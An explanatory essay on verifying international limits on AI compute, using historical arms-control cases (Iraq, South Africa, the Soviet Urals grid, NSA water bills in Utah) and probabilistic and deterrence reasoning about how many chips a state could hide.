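Iraq couldn't recreate the records that its suppliers held abroad. In December 1994 UNSCOM asked several governments what they knew about sales of biological materials to Iraq. JTA, a news agency, relays a press report that Israel supplied copies of documents on ten tonnes of growth medium from a British company. A potential supplier also confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq denied. But Iraq had named a false destination when it bought a fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria, so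 an inspector relying on the seller's file would have gone to the wrong site.

By early 1995, at least two members of the Security Council were pressing to lift trade sanctions on Iraq. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* (1996) says that the growth-medium evidence convinced them Iraq was hiding a major programme. Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological programme until July. In August Hussein Kamal, a general and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left the country, and as a result UNSCOM obtained a large cache of documents. In October UNSCOM (1995) reported that much of the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations and that UNSCOM would also have to revise some of its own assessments.

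UNSCOM (1999) concluded that it couldn't present a material balance for Iraq's biological programme because neither side of the balance had a firm basis. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives a later total of 42 tonnes of growth medium imported, three tonnes more than the figure UNSCOM had used to confront Iraq. The growth medium was therefore very good evidence that Iraq had a programme, but it couldn't reliably show how much anthrax Iraq had made.

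### Operating records in South Africa

South Africa enriched its own uranium, so no foreign supplier could say how much it had. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and then declared its stock to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had to check that the declaration was complete. VERTIC (2021), a group that studies arms-control verification, calls this the only practical experience of trying to verify how much material an enrichment programme had produced outside international safeguards.

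Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and leaves behind a much larger quantity of depleted uranium. In principle a checker can account for all of it:

U-235 in the feed = U-235 in the enriched product + U-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an apparent mismatch between the two sides at each of the country's two enrichment plants. At the pilot plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium, the operators had measured this valuable product carefully but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium. In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former inspector recalled that almost all the material was in this waste, which the operators hauled away. A modest error in measuring the waste could therefore be large compared with the amount of bomb-grade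 uranium.

South Africa first offered the pilot plant's operating records. The IAEA considered these insufficient, and South Africa agreed to add the plant's accounts, the records of the country's larger plant and the history of its uranium movements. The files included the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980. Inspectors checked the records at random and looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated. The electricity, equipment, feed and product records were consistent with one another and with South Africa's declared output.

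This was partly luck, because safeguards agreements require a country to keep such records for only five years, and South Africa had kept about 15 years' worth. The inspectors also worried about forgery. Their recollections, also published by PNNL, describe giving samples of the paper to the FBI and agencies in other countries, all of which confirmed the dates. South Africa wouldn't identify the foreign suppliers of some imported uranium, so the inspectors never saw the shipping documents for it.

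In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of anything missing from the inventory. Neither South Africa's declaration nor the IAEA's report mentioned nuclear weapons, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Six months later President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it signed its safeguards agreement. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) gives the number as seven.

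The inspectors had apparently counted the uranium correctly without learning what it had been for. Similarly, an inspector could count every chip in a military data centre and still not know what the army had trained on them. South Africa was also unusually willing to be inspected, because it had already given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it. Even so, von Baeckmann and colleagues say the work required extensive cooperation from the authorities. A government running a secret AI project has an incentive to withhold such cooperation.

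### A photograph from the Urals

The Soviet Union treated electricity supply in the Urals as secret because several of its nuclear plants were there. The CIA wanted the figures because a plant's output of bomb material is proportional to the power it uses. The agency's economists tried to estimate the region's generation and subtract ordinary consumption, much as an energy balance does today. In a second effort, the engineer Charles Reeves tried to work out the flow of power along each line.

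In August 1958 Reeves, who had once controlled electricity for the Boston area, found a photograph in *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine. It showed the control room in Sverdlovsk from which engineers ran the Urals grid, with a diagram of the network on the wall. Censors had covered the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges. Lowenhaupt (1967), in *The Decryption of a Picture*, describes how Reeves, his colleague at the CIA, read it anyway:

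1. He recognised one panel as the Kama hydroelectric station because its connections matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal.
2. He followed known power lines from there to other panels. British visitors had counted five generators at one power station and eight at another, and the panels he thought represented these stations had five and eight symbols.
3. He compared the lines with published distances. A Soviet anniversary book gave the length of a line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and got only as far as Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium-enrichment plant.
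4. He calculated how much power the lines and generators could deliver to each nuclear site.

Over eight months, Reeves used 103 Soviet newspaper and journal references, 11 reports from returning prisoners of war, about 25 local photographs and some pictures from reconnaissance balloons. In April 1959 he estimated that Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, give or take 15 percent, and that the plutonium site at Kyshtym used 150 MW, give or take 30 percent.

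A U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk that July, and the images suggested that his figure was about 10 percent too high. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so the less certain of the two estimates went unchecked. The error for Verkh Neyvinsk was far smaller than the error in the CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending, which the agency had to double in 1976.

A good estimate of power use didn't give the CIA a good estimate of uranium production. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, writes that by 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate power estimates for the Soviet enrichment plants but was very unsure how efficiently they used that power. It also missed that the Soviets had begun using centrifuges, which need much less electricity. A pilot centrifuge plant opened at Verkh Neyvinsk in 1957, a year before Reeves saw the photograph, and a full industrial plant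 was running there by 1964. An American intelligence estimate from that year considered significant production by centrifuge unlikely.

The same mistake is easy to make with chips. At the example company's 1.66 kilowatts per chip, 1,000 MW would run about 600,000 H100s, and a 15 percent error in the power would put the number between 510,000 and 690,000. But if the owner had newer chips that did 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt, the improvement Epoch AI projects at Google's Omaha site over two years, the site would have about 1.6 million H100e, far outside that range.

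### Water bills in Utah

The case closest to AI compute is a $1.7 billion data centre that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals-intelligence service, built in Bluffdale, Utah. The city sells the site water for cooling, so the small local utility was producing monthly bills for a secret agency's data centre.

*The Salt Lake Tribune* asked Bluffdale for the NSA data center's water records to find out how much water the site used. The city refused, citing the NSA's objection that releasing them could threaten the site's security. DatacenterDynamics' *Committee orders Bluffdale to release NSA data center water records* reports that the city argued on appeal that water use could reveal computing power. The Utah State Records Committee rejected this argument and voted 5–0 for the reporter. Its *State Records Committee Decisions & Orders* lists the appeal as granted.

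The water bills were much lower than expected. According to the Associated Press (2014), consumption peaked at 6.2 million gallons in July 2013, although army engineers had forecast a million gallons a day. James Bamford, who has written several books about the NSA, guessed that the centre wasn't fully running. Electrical problems had delayed its opening, and the NSA wouldn't say whether it was in operation. Data Center Knowledge (2014) reported another explanation. Engineers size a cooling system for the hottest hour of the year, so average use could be 20 to 30 percent of that peak even with every server busy.

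Both explanations are probably right. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.57 kilowatt-hours of heat, so 6.2 million gallons could remove an average of about 21 MW over the month. The Standard-Examiner's *Yes, data centers use a lot of water* (2022) puts the site's power at 65 MW. Some heat can escape without evaporating water, but less does in July than in winter, so the centre was probably running well below capacity. The forecast was also too high to indicate ordinary use, because evaporating a million gallons a day would remove about 107 MW of heat, more than the whole site could produce.

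Later bills are consistent with this. Grist reports that the centre used more than 126 million gallons of water in the year to September 2025. That is an average of about 10.5 million a month, well above the highest month of 2013.

Comparing different sites is much less informative. Grist also describes a commercial campus in Bluffdale that has 2.5 times as much data-centre space as the NSA's but used 7.7 million gallons in the same year, so the NSA used about 40 times as much water per square foot. Another Utah data centre recirculates its cooling water and used only three million gallons, two-thirds of it on landscaping. Its chief executive estimates that evaporative cooling would have taken about 250 million. A checker can learn something from a change in one site's water bill, but can't use the bill to estimate the number of servers without knowing how the site is cooled. Even then, the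 bill wouldn't show whether the servers held AI chips.

The records are also easy to withhold from the public. After losing the case, Bluffdale decided that its own council, not the state committee, would hear future appeals, according to KSL's *Bluffdale to no longer defer to Utah records panel*. Companies can get similar protection by contract. In 2018 the nearby city of Eagle Mountain agreed to keep the monthly water use of a Meta data centre confidential and to tell the company whenever anyone requested its records.

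### Who held the records

| Case | Holder of the main record | Gap | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Foreign suppliers and their governments | 39 tonnes bought, under 0.2 tonnes a year needed | Iraq's admission, then a cache of documents after a defection |
| South Africa | The government under inspection | An apparent discrepancy in the U-235 balance | Records the government opened, then its own disclosure |
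| Urals | The Soviet state, which published fragments | None, since there was no declaration to compare | Photographs from a spy plane, for one site |
| Utah | A city water utility | About a fifth of the forecast, in the peak month | Nothing official |

In Iraq and Utah, the most useful records belonged to someone outside the secret programme who had an ordinary business reason to keep them. Iraq had no power over a British company's files. The NSA had some influence over Bluffdale, but a state law and a persistent newspaper overcame it. The South African government held the records itself, and they helped because it chose to open them.

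For chips, this is another reason to look to suppliers outside the buyer's country. An American company that sells to the Pentagon is in much the same position as Bluffdale, but a foreign inspector has no equivalent of Utah's records law to make it release its records. A Chinese newspaper, too, probably could not force a city to publish an army data centre's water bills.

The Urals case fits this pattern least well. No friendly outsider held the Soviet grid's records, and Reeves succeeded by combining pieces of information that the censors had considered harmless. But he already knew roughly where the nuclear plants were. His method measured the power going to known or suspected sites, and it would have been much harder to find new ones that way.

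American analysts had also tried to follow Soviet supplies soon after the Second World War. According to a CIA history, they wanted to know how much calcium a factory at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, would make, where the calcium would go, and how much of it ordinary German industry used. UNSCOM asked essentially the same questions about growth medium almost fifty years later, and a chip inspector would start with them too.

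UNSCOM also had a great deal of power to follow up on the records in Iraq. It could enter sites, install cameras and interview staff, and Iraq needed its approval to escape sanctions. An inspector who brought similar invoices to a major military power could expect less cooperation.

### How AI chips differ from uranium and growth medium

The question about ordinary use is the hardest to answer for chips. Iraq's hospitals needed so little growth medium that 39 tonnes had no innocent explanation, but a country's legitimate demand for AI chips has no such limit. China's official total at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, so a hidden cluster of 100,000 would be about 6 percent of it. Almost any ministry or company could offer a plausible civilian reason for buying some, so a surplus alone would rarely be strong evidence of a secret programme.

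Chips also become outdated within a few years, so somebody counting AI chips could probably ignore purchases from 15 years ago. In South Africa, the IAEA needed the enrichment plants' whole history because uranium enriched in 1978 was still usable in 1991. But the short life of chips also means the investigation has to be quick. Iraq bought its growth medium in 1988, inspectors arrived in 1991, and the admission came in 1995. At that pace, a checker would expose a secret chip purchase from 2026 in 2033, when the chips would be obsolete and the army might have been using the resulting model for years.

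Nuclear inspectors can also look for physical traces. The IAEA took environmental samples around two sites in South Africa, and in Iraq its experts flew by helicopter to sample rivers and other surface water from near the Turkish border to Basra. Computing leaves no comparable residue. Once the owner has removed the servers, an inspector might find heavy power cables and cooling pipes in the empty building, but no evidence of what the chips did. The product of the computing is a file that can be copied to another country in hours, whereas South Africa's enriched uranium was still in the country to be weighed and analysed.

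Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium, because they can be counted individually. Part of South Africa's uranium was inside pipes and equipment, where the operators had no suitable instruments to measure it. Iraq's Scud missiles are a better comparison. Iraq had imported 819 of them from one supplier, and UNSCOM eventually accounted for all but two. UNSCOM also received numerous reports of Scuds from other countries but found no evidence for any of them.

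This is about the best result a chip inspector could hope for. It required a trustworthy total from the supplier, and matching it for AI chips would mean accounting for hundreds of thousands of objects small enough to fit in a suitcase.

### Successes are easier to find than failures

These four cases can't show how often record checks work, because programmes that nobody discovered are missing from the history. Suppose ten governments ran secret programmes and records helped to expose four. If the other six were never discovered, a historian would count four successes in four cases.

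Some failures do emerge later, and Bukharin could describe the missed centrifuges because Russian participants wrote about them decades afterwards. He adds that American intelligence had identified all the Soviet centres for producing bomb material by 1965, but seems to have missed facilities without distinctive signatures. The CIA may not have known in the 1960s about several research institutes and factories for non-nuclear warhead parts in Moscow and other large cities. A modest AI cluster in an ordinary office district would be more like those sites than like a 1,000 MW enrichment plant.

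The surviving accounts are also selective, because estimates that proved wrong or that nobody could check are less attractive to write about. Lowenhaupt was a CIA officer describing a colleague's success in the agency's own journal, and he remarks that analysts very seldom get such confirmation.

Gaps in records can also suggest weapons that no longer exist. In 1995, a gap of 17 tonnes in Iraq's accounts helped expose a real programme. Iraq never fully explained what had happened to its growth medium and other weapons materials, and the United States and Britain cited such gaps as evidence of hidden weapons before they invaded in 2003. American-led teams then searched the country and found no stockpiles of biological weapons. The gaps remained mostly because Iraq had destroyed its weapons and kept poor records of doing so.

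## Combining the evidence to bound what a state could hide

After the experience in Iraq, a checker who finds 100,000 chips missing from a state's records has to decide how much weight to give that gap and whether other evidence supports it. Wasil and colleagues compare verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese because each has holes that the others may cover. Combining methods works better when each signal is strong and the holes are in different places.

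### How much a weak signal is worth

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the evidence if the cluster exists ÷ chance of seeing it if the cluster doesn't exist

A ratio above 1 makes a hidden cluster more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. The checker starts with a prior, meaning the probability before looking at the evidence, converts it into odds, and multiplies:

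final odds = prior odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a checker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state has a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three pieces of evidence then arrive:

| Illustrative evidence | Chance if the cluster exists | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
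| About 100,000 H100e missing from the chip records | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| A satellite search finds nothing | 30% | 90% | 1/3 |
| An insider reports a secret project | 20% | 2% | 10 |

The final odds are 1/9 × 2 × 1/3 × 10, or about 0.74, which is a probability of 43 percent. The missing chips only double the odds, because honest states' records have gaps too. The insider's report matters most, but only because the example assumes that false reports are rare. If people invented such stories 10 percent of the time instead of 2, the probability would be 13 percent. The unfounded reports of Scuds in Iraq suggest that 2 percent may be too low.

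If no insider comes forward, the probability falls to about 6 percent, mostly because the estimate no longer has a report to support it. The silence itself is weak evidence against a project, since the example assumes an 80 percent chance that no insider would report a real one.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. With the insider's report included, a checker who started at 1 percent would end at 6 percent, and one who started at 30 percent would end at 74 percent. Two governments could therefore assess the same evidence honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

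Likelihood ratios help to spot arguments that add no evidence. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that a Chinese military complex, probably a hardened command centre, could also conceal a project to build human-level AI. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that a state with such a project would try to conceal it. That is true, so the missing evidence shouldn't reassure anyone very much, but it can't raise the probability that the project exists.

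### When one state controls several signals

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent under each hypothesis. That is a poor assumption about a government, because the same security service may choose the site, disguise the building and vet the staff. A state that evades satellite detection has probably kept its staff quiet as well.

Suppose a state with a hidden cluster is equally likely to have concealed it carelessly or thoroughly. Satellites miss a carelessly hidden site 5 percent of the time and a thoroughly hidden one 55 percent. An insider reports a carelessly hidden site 38 percent of the time and a thoroughly hidden one 2 percent. On average, satellites still miss the site 30 percent of the time and an insider still reports it 20 percent of the time, so each signal alone is as informative as before.

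Together, the empty images and the insider's report are much weaker evidence that the cluster exists. The chance of getting both is now 1.5 percent if it exists and 1.8 percent if it doesn't. The two signals conflict, and a real project would seldom produce both. The final probability that the cluster exists drops from 43 percent to 16 percent.

Correlation also weakens reassuring evidence. Suppose nobody talks, and the state hands over grid readings and official statistics that show no sign of a hidden cluster. If each of these is as strong as the evidence from the satellite search, the probability of a hidden cluster falls below 1 percent. But a state that owns the meters and compiles the statistics could alter both, and a state with a hidden cluster would then be as likely to report clean figures as a state without one.

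| Evidence, including the missing chips and empty images | Signals treated as independent | Allowing for state control |
|---|---|---|
| An insider's report | 43% | 16% |
| No report | 6% | 7% |
| No report, clean grid readings and clean official statistics | 0.7% | 7% |

A checker should give more weight to who controls the sources of evidence than to how many there are. Two sets of figures from the same ministry may be wrong for the same reason, while a foreign supplier's ledger and a neighbouring country's electricity meter can be wrong for different reasons.

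### How many chips could escape a monitored agreement

The published bounds are expert judgments because there is no known case to test them against. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring if the treaty were in force. Owners might hide chips before it began, or buy gaming chips and modify them for AI, though he thinks inspectors could easily detect the second method. He expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips burn out, but knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

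The other main estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China monitor each other's chips. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. A supplement estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both countries act competently.

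The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e, before accounting for the chance that someone later detects the project. For the story, one branch of the scenario assumes a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100e, out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, which is well within the estimated range.

| Figure | H100e | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Scher's guess | 10,000–500,000 | 0.05–2.5% of the stock at the end of 2025 |
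| Covert-project supplement, 80 percent range | About 200,000–2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% of the 2029 stock |
| Covert-project supplement, median | 1.5 million | About 0.75% of the 2029 stock |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | About 0.25% of the 2029 stock |

The estimates differ widely in chip counts but overlap almost entirely as shares. Most of the difference probably comes from the date, since the scenario assumes ten times as many chips worldwide as existed at the end of 2025. This explanation is a guess, because Scher doesn't give a year for his estimate. The two estimates also measure different things. Scher's covers chips still undetected after inspections, while the supplement's covers chips that one well-prepared state could set aside beforehand.

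Both estimates rely on similar reasoning, so their overlap isn't strong confirmation. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to the scenario, gives that reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He argues that most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia can lead investigators to the rest. He says this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent is close to the top of the supplement's range, so his estimate is one of the more cautious ones. In an interview summarised in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, says that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. However, an army may leave a data centre out of its declaration even if the site is large enough to declare.

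A small share of the world's chips can be a large share of one country's. At the end of 2025, 1.4 percent of the world total was about 280,000 H100e, or 16 percent of China's estimated total, including smuggled chips.

The two ends of the range imply very different projects. By Parshall's figures, 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. At the same efficiency, 10,000 would need four years and 500,000 would need about a month. Even 500,000 would be modest compared with the leading companies' resources. Epoch AI projected in late 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

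The scenario therefore predicts that a covert project would fall far behind. In its model, the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. One reader asked why this would take ten years when open laboratories were about to do it in one. The team replied that compute drives progress, and that the covert project would have 500,000 H100e while the open laboratories had about 100 million for research. The scenario also proposes limiting how many new algorithms leak to the covert project. The argument is reasonable as long as compute remains the main constraint, but the team acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the uncertainty is still substantial.

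### Inspectors and people who talk

Baker and colleagues drew on a literature review and 18 expert interviews to propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

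The technical layers need physical access to the chips, so they mainly help with sites that a state has declared. For an undeclared military site, a verifier depends mostly on the three human layers: whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of a project's accomplices, interviews depend on how well those accomplices lie, and intelligence is hard for third parties to verify. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to the six layers.

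The case for the human layers is still good, because these methods need no new technology and a large project employs many people. If each of 500 staff had a 0.1 percent chance of talking in a given year, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one would talk. For 50 staff, it would be only 5 percent. These illustrative figures again assume that people act independently, and a government that vets everybody for loyalty would lower all the chances at once. The three layers also rely on many of the same people, so they are less independent of one another than a network device is of a whistleblower.

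*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests encouraging whistleblowers with a programme modelled on the American securities regulator's, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Asylum is probably more important for a military project, because no regulator will collect a fine from the army, and an engineer who reports the project may face a charge of treason.

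Scher thinks intelligence agencies would find AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. AI systems may also do much of the research by the time any agreement starts. If a project replaced 450 of its 500 researchers with software, agencies would have far fewer people to bribe, question or recruit.

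Inspections could help where people stay silent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher recommends a similar power for AI, but notes that no country has ever used the one in the convention. It is hard to know whether that is because the power deters cheating or because governments consider it too provocative to use.

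MIRI suggests strengthening supplier records by putting video cameras in chip factories, counting components by hand at each stage of production, and checking that workers destroy defective parts. These measures would not cover chips that left the factory before inspectors arrived, so estimates of the hidden stock concentrate on the period before a deal.

### Whether political will is enough

Scher argues that a lack of political will holds verification back more than physical impossibility does, "at least for now". If leaders believed that superintelligence would probably kill everybody, he expects they would accept very intrusive inspections, spend billions on better methods and threaten force against anyone who refused. He has a point about access, because many of the obstacles, such as secret contracts and state-owned meters, exist because governments want them to.

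A leader can fear a technology and still want to be the only one who has it. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter argued that frightened governments wouldn't attempt a covert project. He estimated a chance of over 70 percent that espionage would expose one, assuming a world that had already dismantled its chip industry. Another participant replied that the United States and China could each still gain power by building something stronger than the treaty allowed. Greater fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but each would then have a reason to exceed that limit too. The reply seems right about the incentive, although governments sometimes keep promises they would gain from breaking.

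Political will also can't keep dangerous projects from needing less computing over time. Alexander says that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement between rivals who distrust each other can work, because anybody could hide a few scattered machines. Research may escape control even earlier. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had used fewer than 8 H100e to develop about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models. He calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. Some advances work only at larger scale, though, and testing those would require more chips, which would make the project easier to find.

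A bound measured in chips therefore goes out of date even if nobody hides another chip. Suppose that a dangerous training run needs 2.5 million H100e and that better algorithms halve the requirement every year. A hidden stock of 500,000 would be enough after a little over two years, and a stock of 100,000 would be enough in less than five. Hidden chips would have to fail very quickly to offset the falling requirement.

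### Military exemptions

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues see limited use for satellites and espionage in checking what a state's computers are doing. They expect that a serious effort would make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years through cooperative methods, in which the inspected state helps to prove its own compliance. This would require purpose-built monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, to analyse the results without revealing secrets.

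They are much more pessimistic about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years of work. The main obstacle is what they call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the information that would prove an army is obeying the rules could also show an enemy how that army fights. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* adds that inspectors could once tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by its neutron emissions, but a model's code and weights give no comparable sign of how it will behave.

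A military data centre is technically easier to inspect than a drone because it stays in one place and contains the same kinds of chips as a commercial one, but governments may still refuse to let a rival's inspectors inside. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. The US Army instead plans to lease land on its bases to commercial data centres, so an ordinary inspection could lead to a dispute about access to a base such as Fort Bragg.

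States will probably ask for military exemptions, and the form of the exemption matters more than whether there is one. If a state can leave military chips off its declaration, it can hide any number by calling them military. If it must declare how many military chips it owns but can keep their use secret, the checker can still test whether the declaration is complete, though not whether it is correct. Help Net Security suggests a similar system that tracks how much computing each country uses for military AI. A cap on exempt chips would limit the damage further. If China could exempt 5 percent of its estimated stock at the end of 2025, about 90,000 H100e would be free of checks on their use but would still appear in the accounts.

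### When a state would cheat anyway

Verification can succeed without finding every chip if it makes cheating a bad bet. A state that cheats receives the gain if it escapes and pays the penalty if others catch it in time. On this simple model, it expects to profit when:

P(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a monitoring system for rival states, uses a similar condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. It points out that a cheat who wants to stay hidden has to evade every check, since being caught once is enough to expose them. Random inspections give the checker the same advantage.

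| Gain compared with penalty | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|
| One-ninth as large | 10% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Three times as large | 75% |
| Nine times as large | 90% |

A company that would save some money by cheating but lose its licence if caught is near the top of the table. A state that expects a decisive military advantage could be near the bottom, especially if it risks only sanctions. Even the commenter's 70 percent chance of exposure would deter such a state only if the gain were less than about 2.3 times the penalty.

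The draft treaty tries to solve this by raising the penalty, up to the destruction of the cheat's AI infrastructure. If that loss were four times as large as the military gain, a 20 percent chance of being caught would be enough to deter cheating. But a nuclear-armed state may doubt that anyone would bomb its bases. If it put the chance of the others carrying out the threat at only one in four, the expected penalty once caught would equal the gain, and the required chance of being caught would rise to 50 percent.

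"Caught" also has to mean that other governments are convinced enough to act. In the example with the insider's report, the evidence left a probability of 16 to 43 percent, which could justify an inspection but hardly an attack. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objects that the deterrence argument works only if an alarm really means cheating. The draft acknowledges that a cheat could blame a malfunction, and that an agreement would collapse if every fault counted as a violation. It proposes that the parties decide in advance how each alarm leads to further disclosure, until they can attribute it to error or malice. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related criticism of the AI Futures Project's scenario, which it says explains in detail how to make computing visible but has no decision procedures.

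A longer project can give the checker more chances to catch it. If the chance of catching a project is 20 percent a year, and each year is independent, a ten-year project has an 89 percent chance of being caught before it finishes, compared with 20 percent for a one-year project. A state whose expected gain equalled the penalty would be deterred from the ten-year project but not the one-year project.
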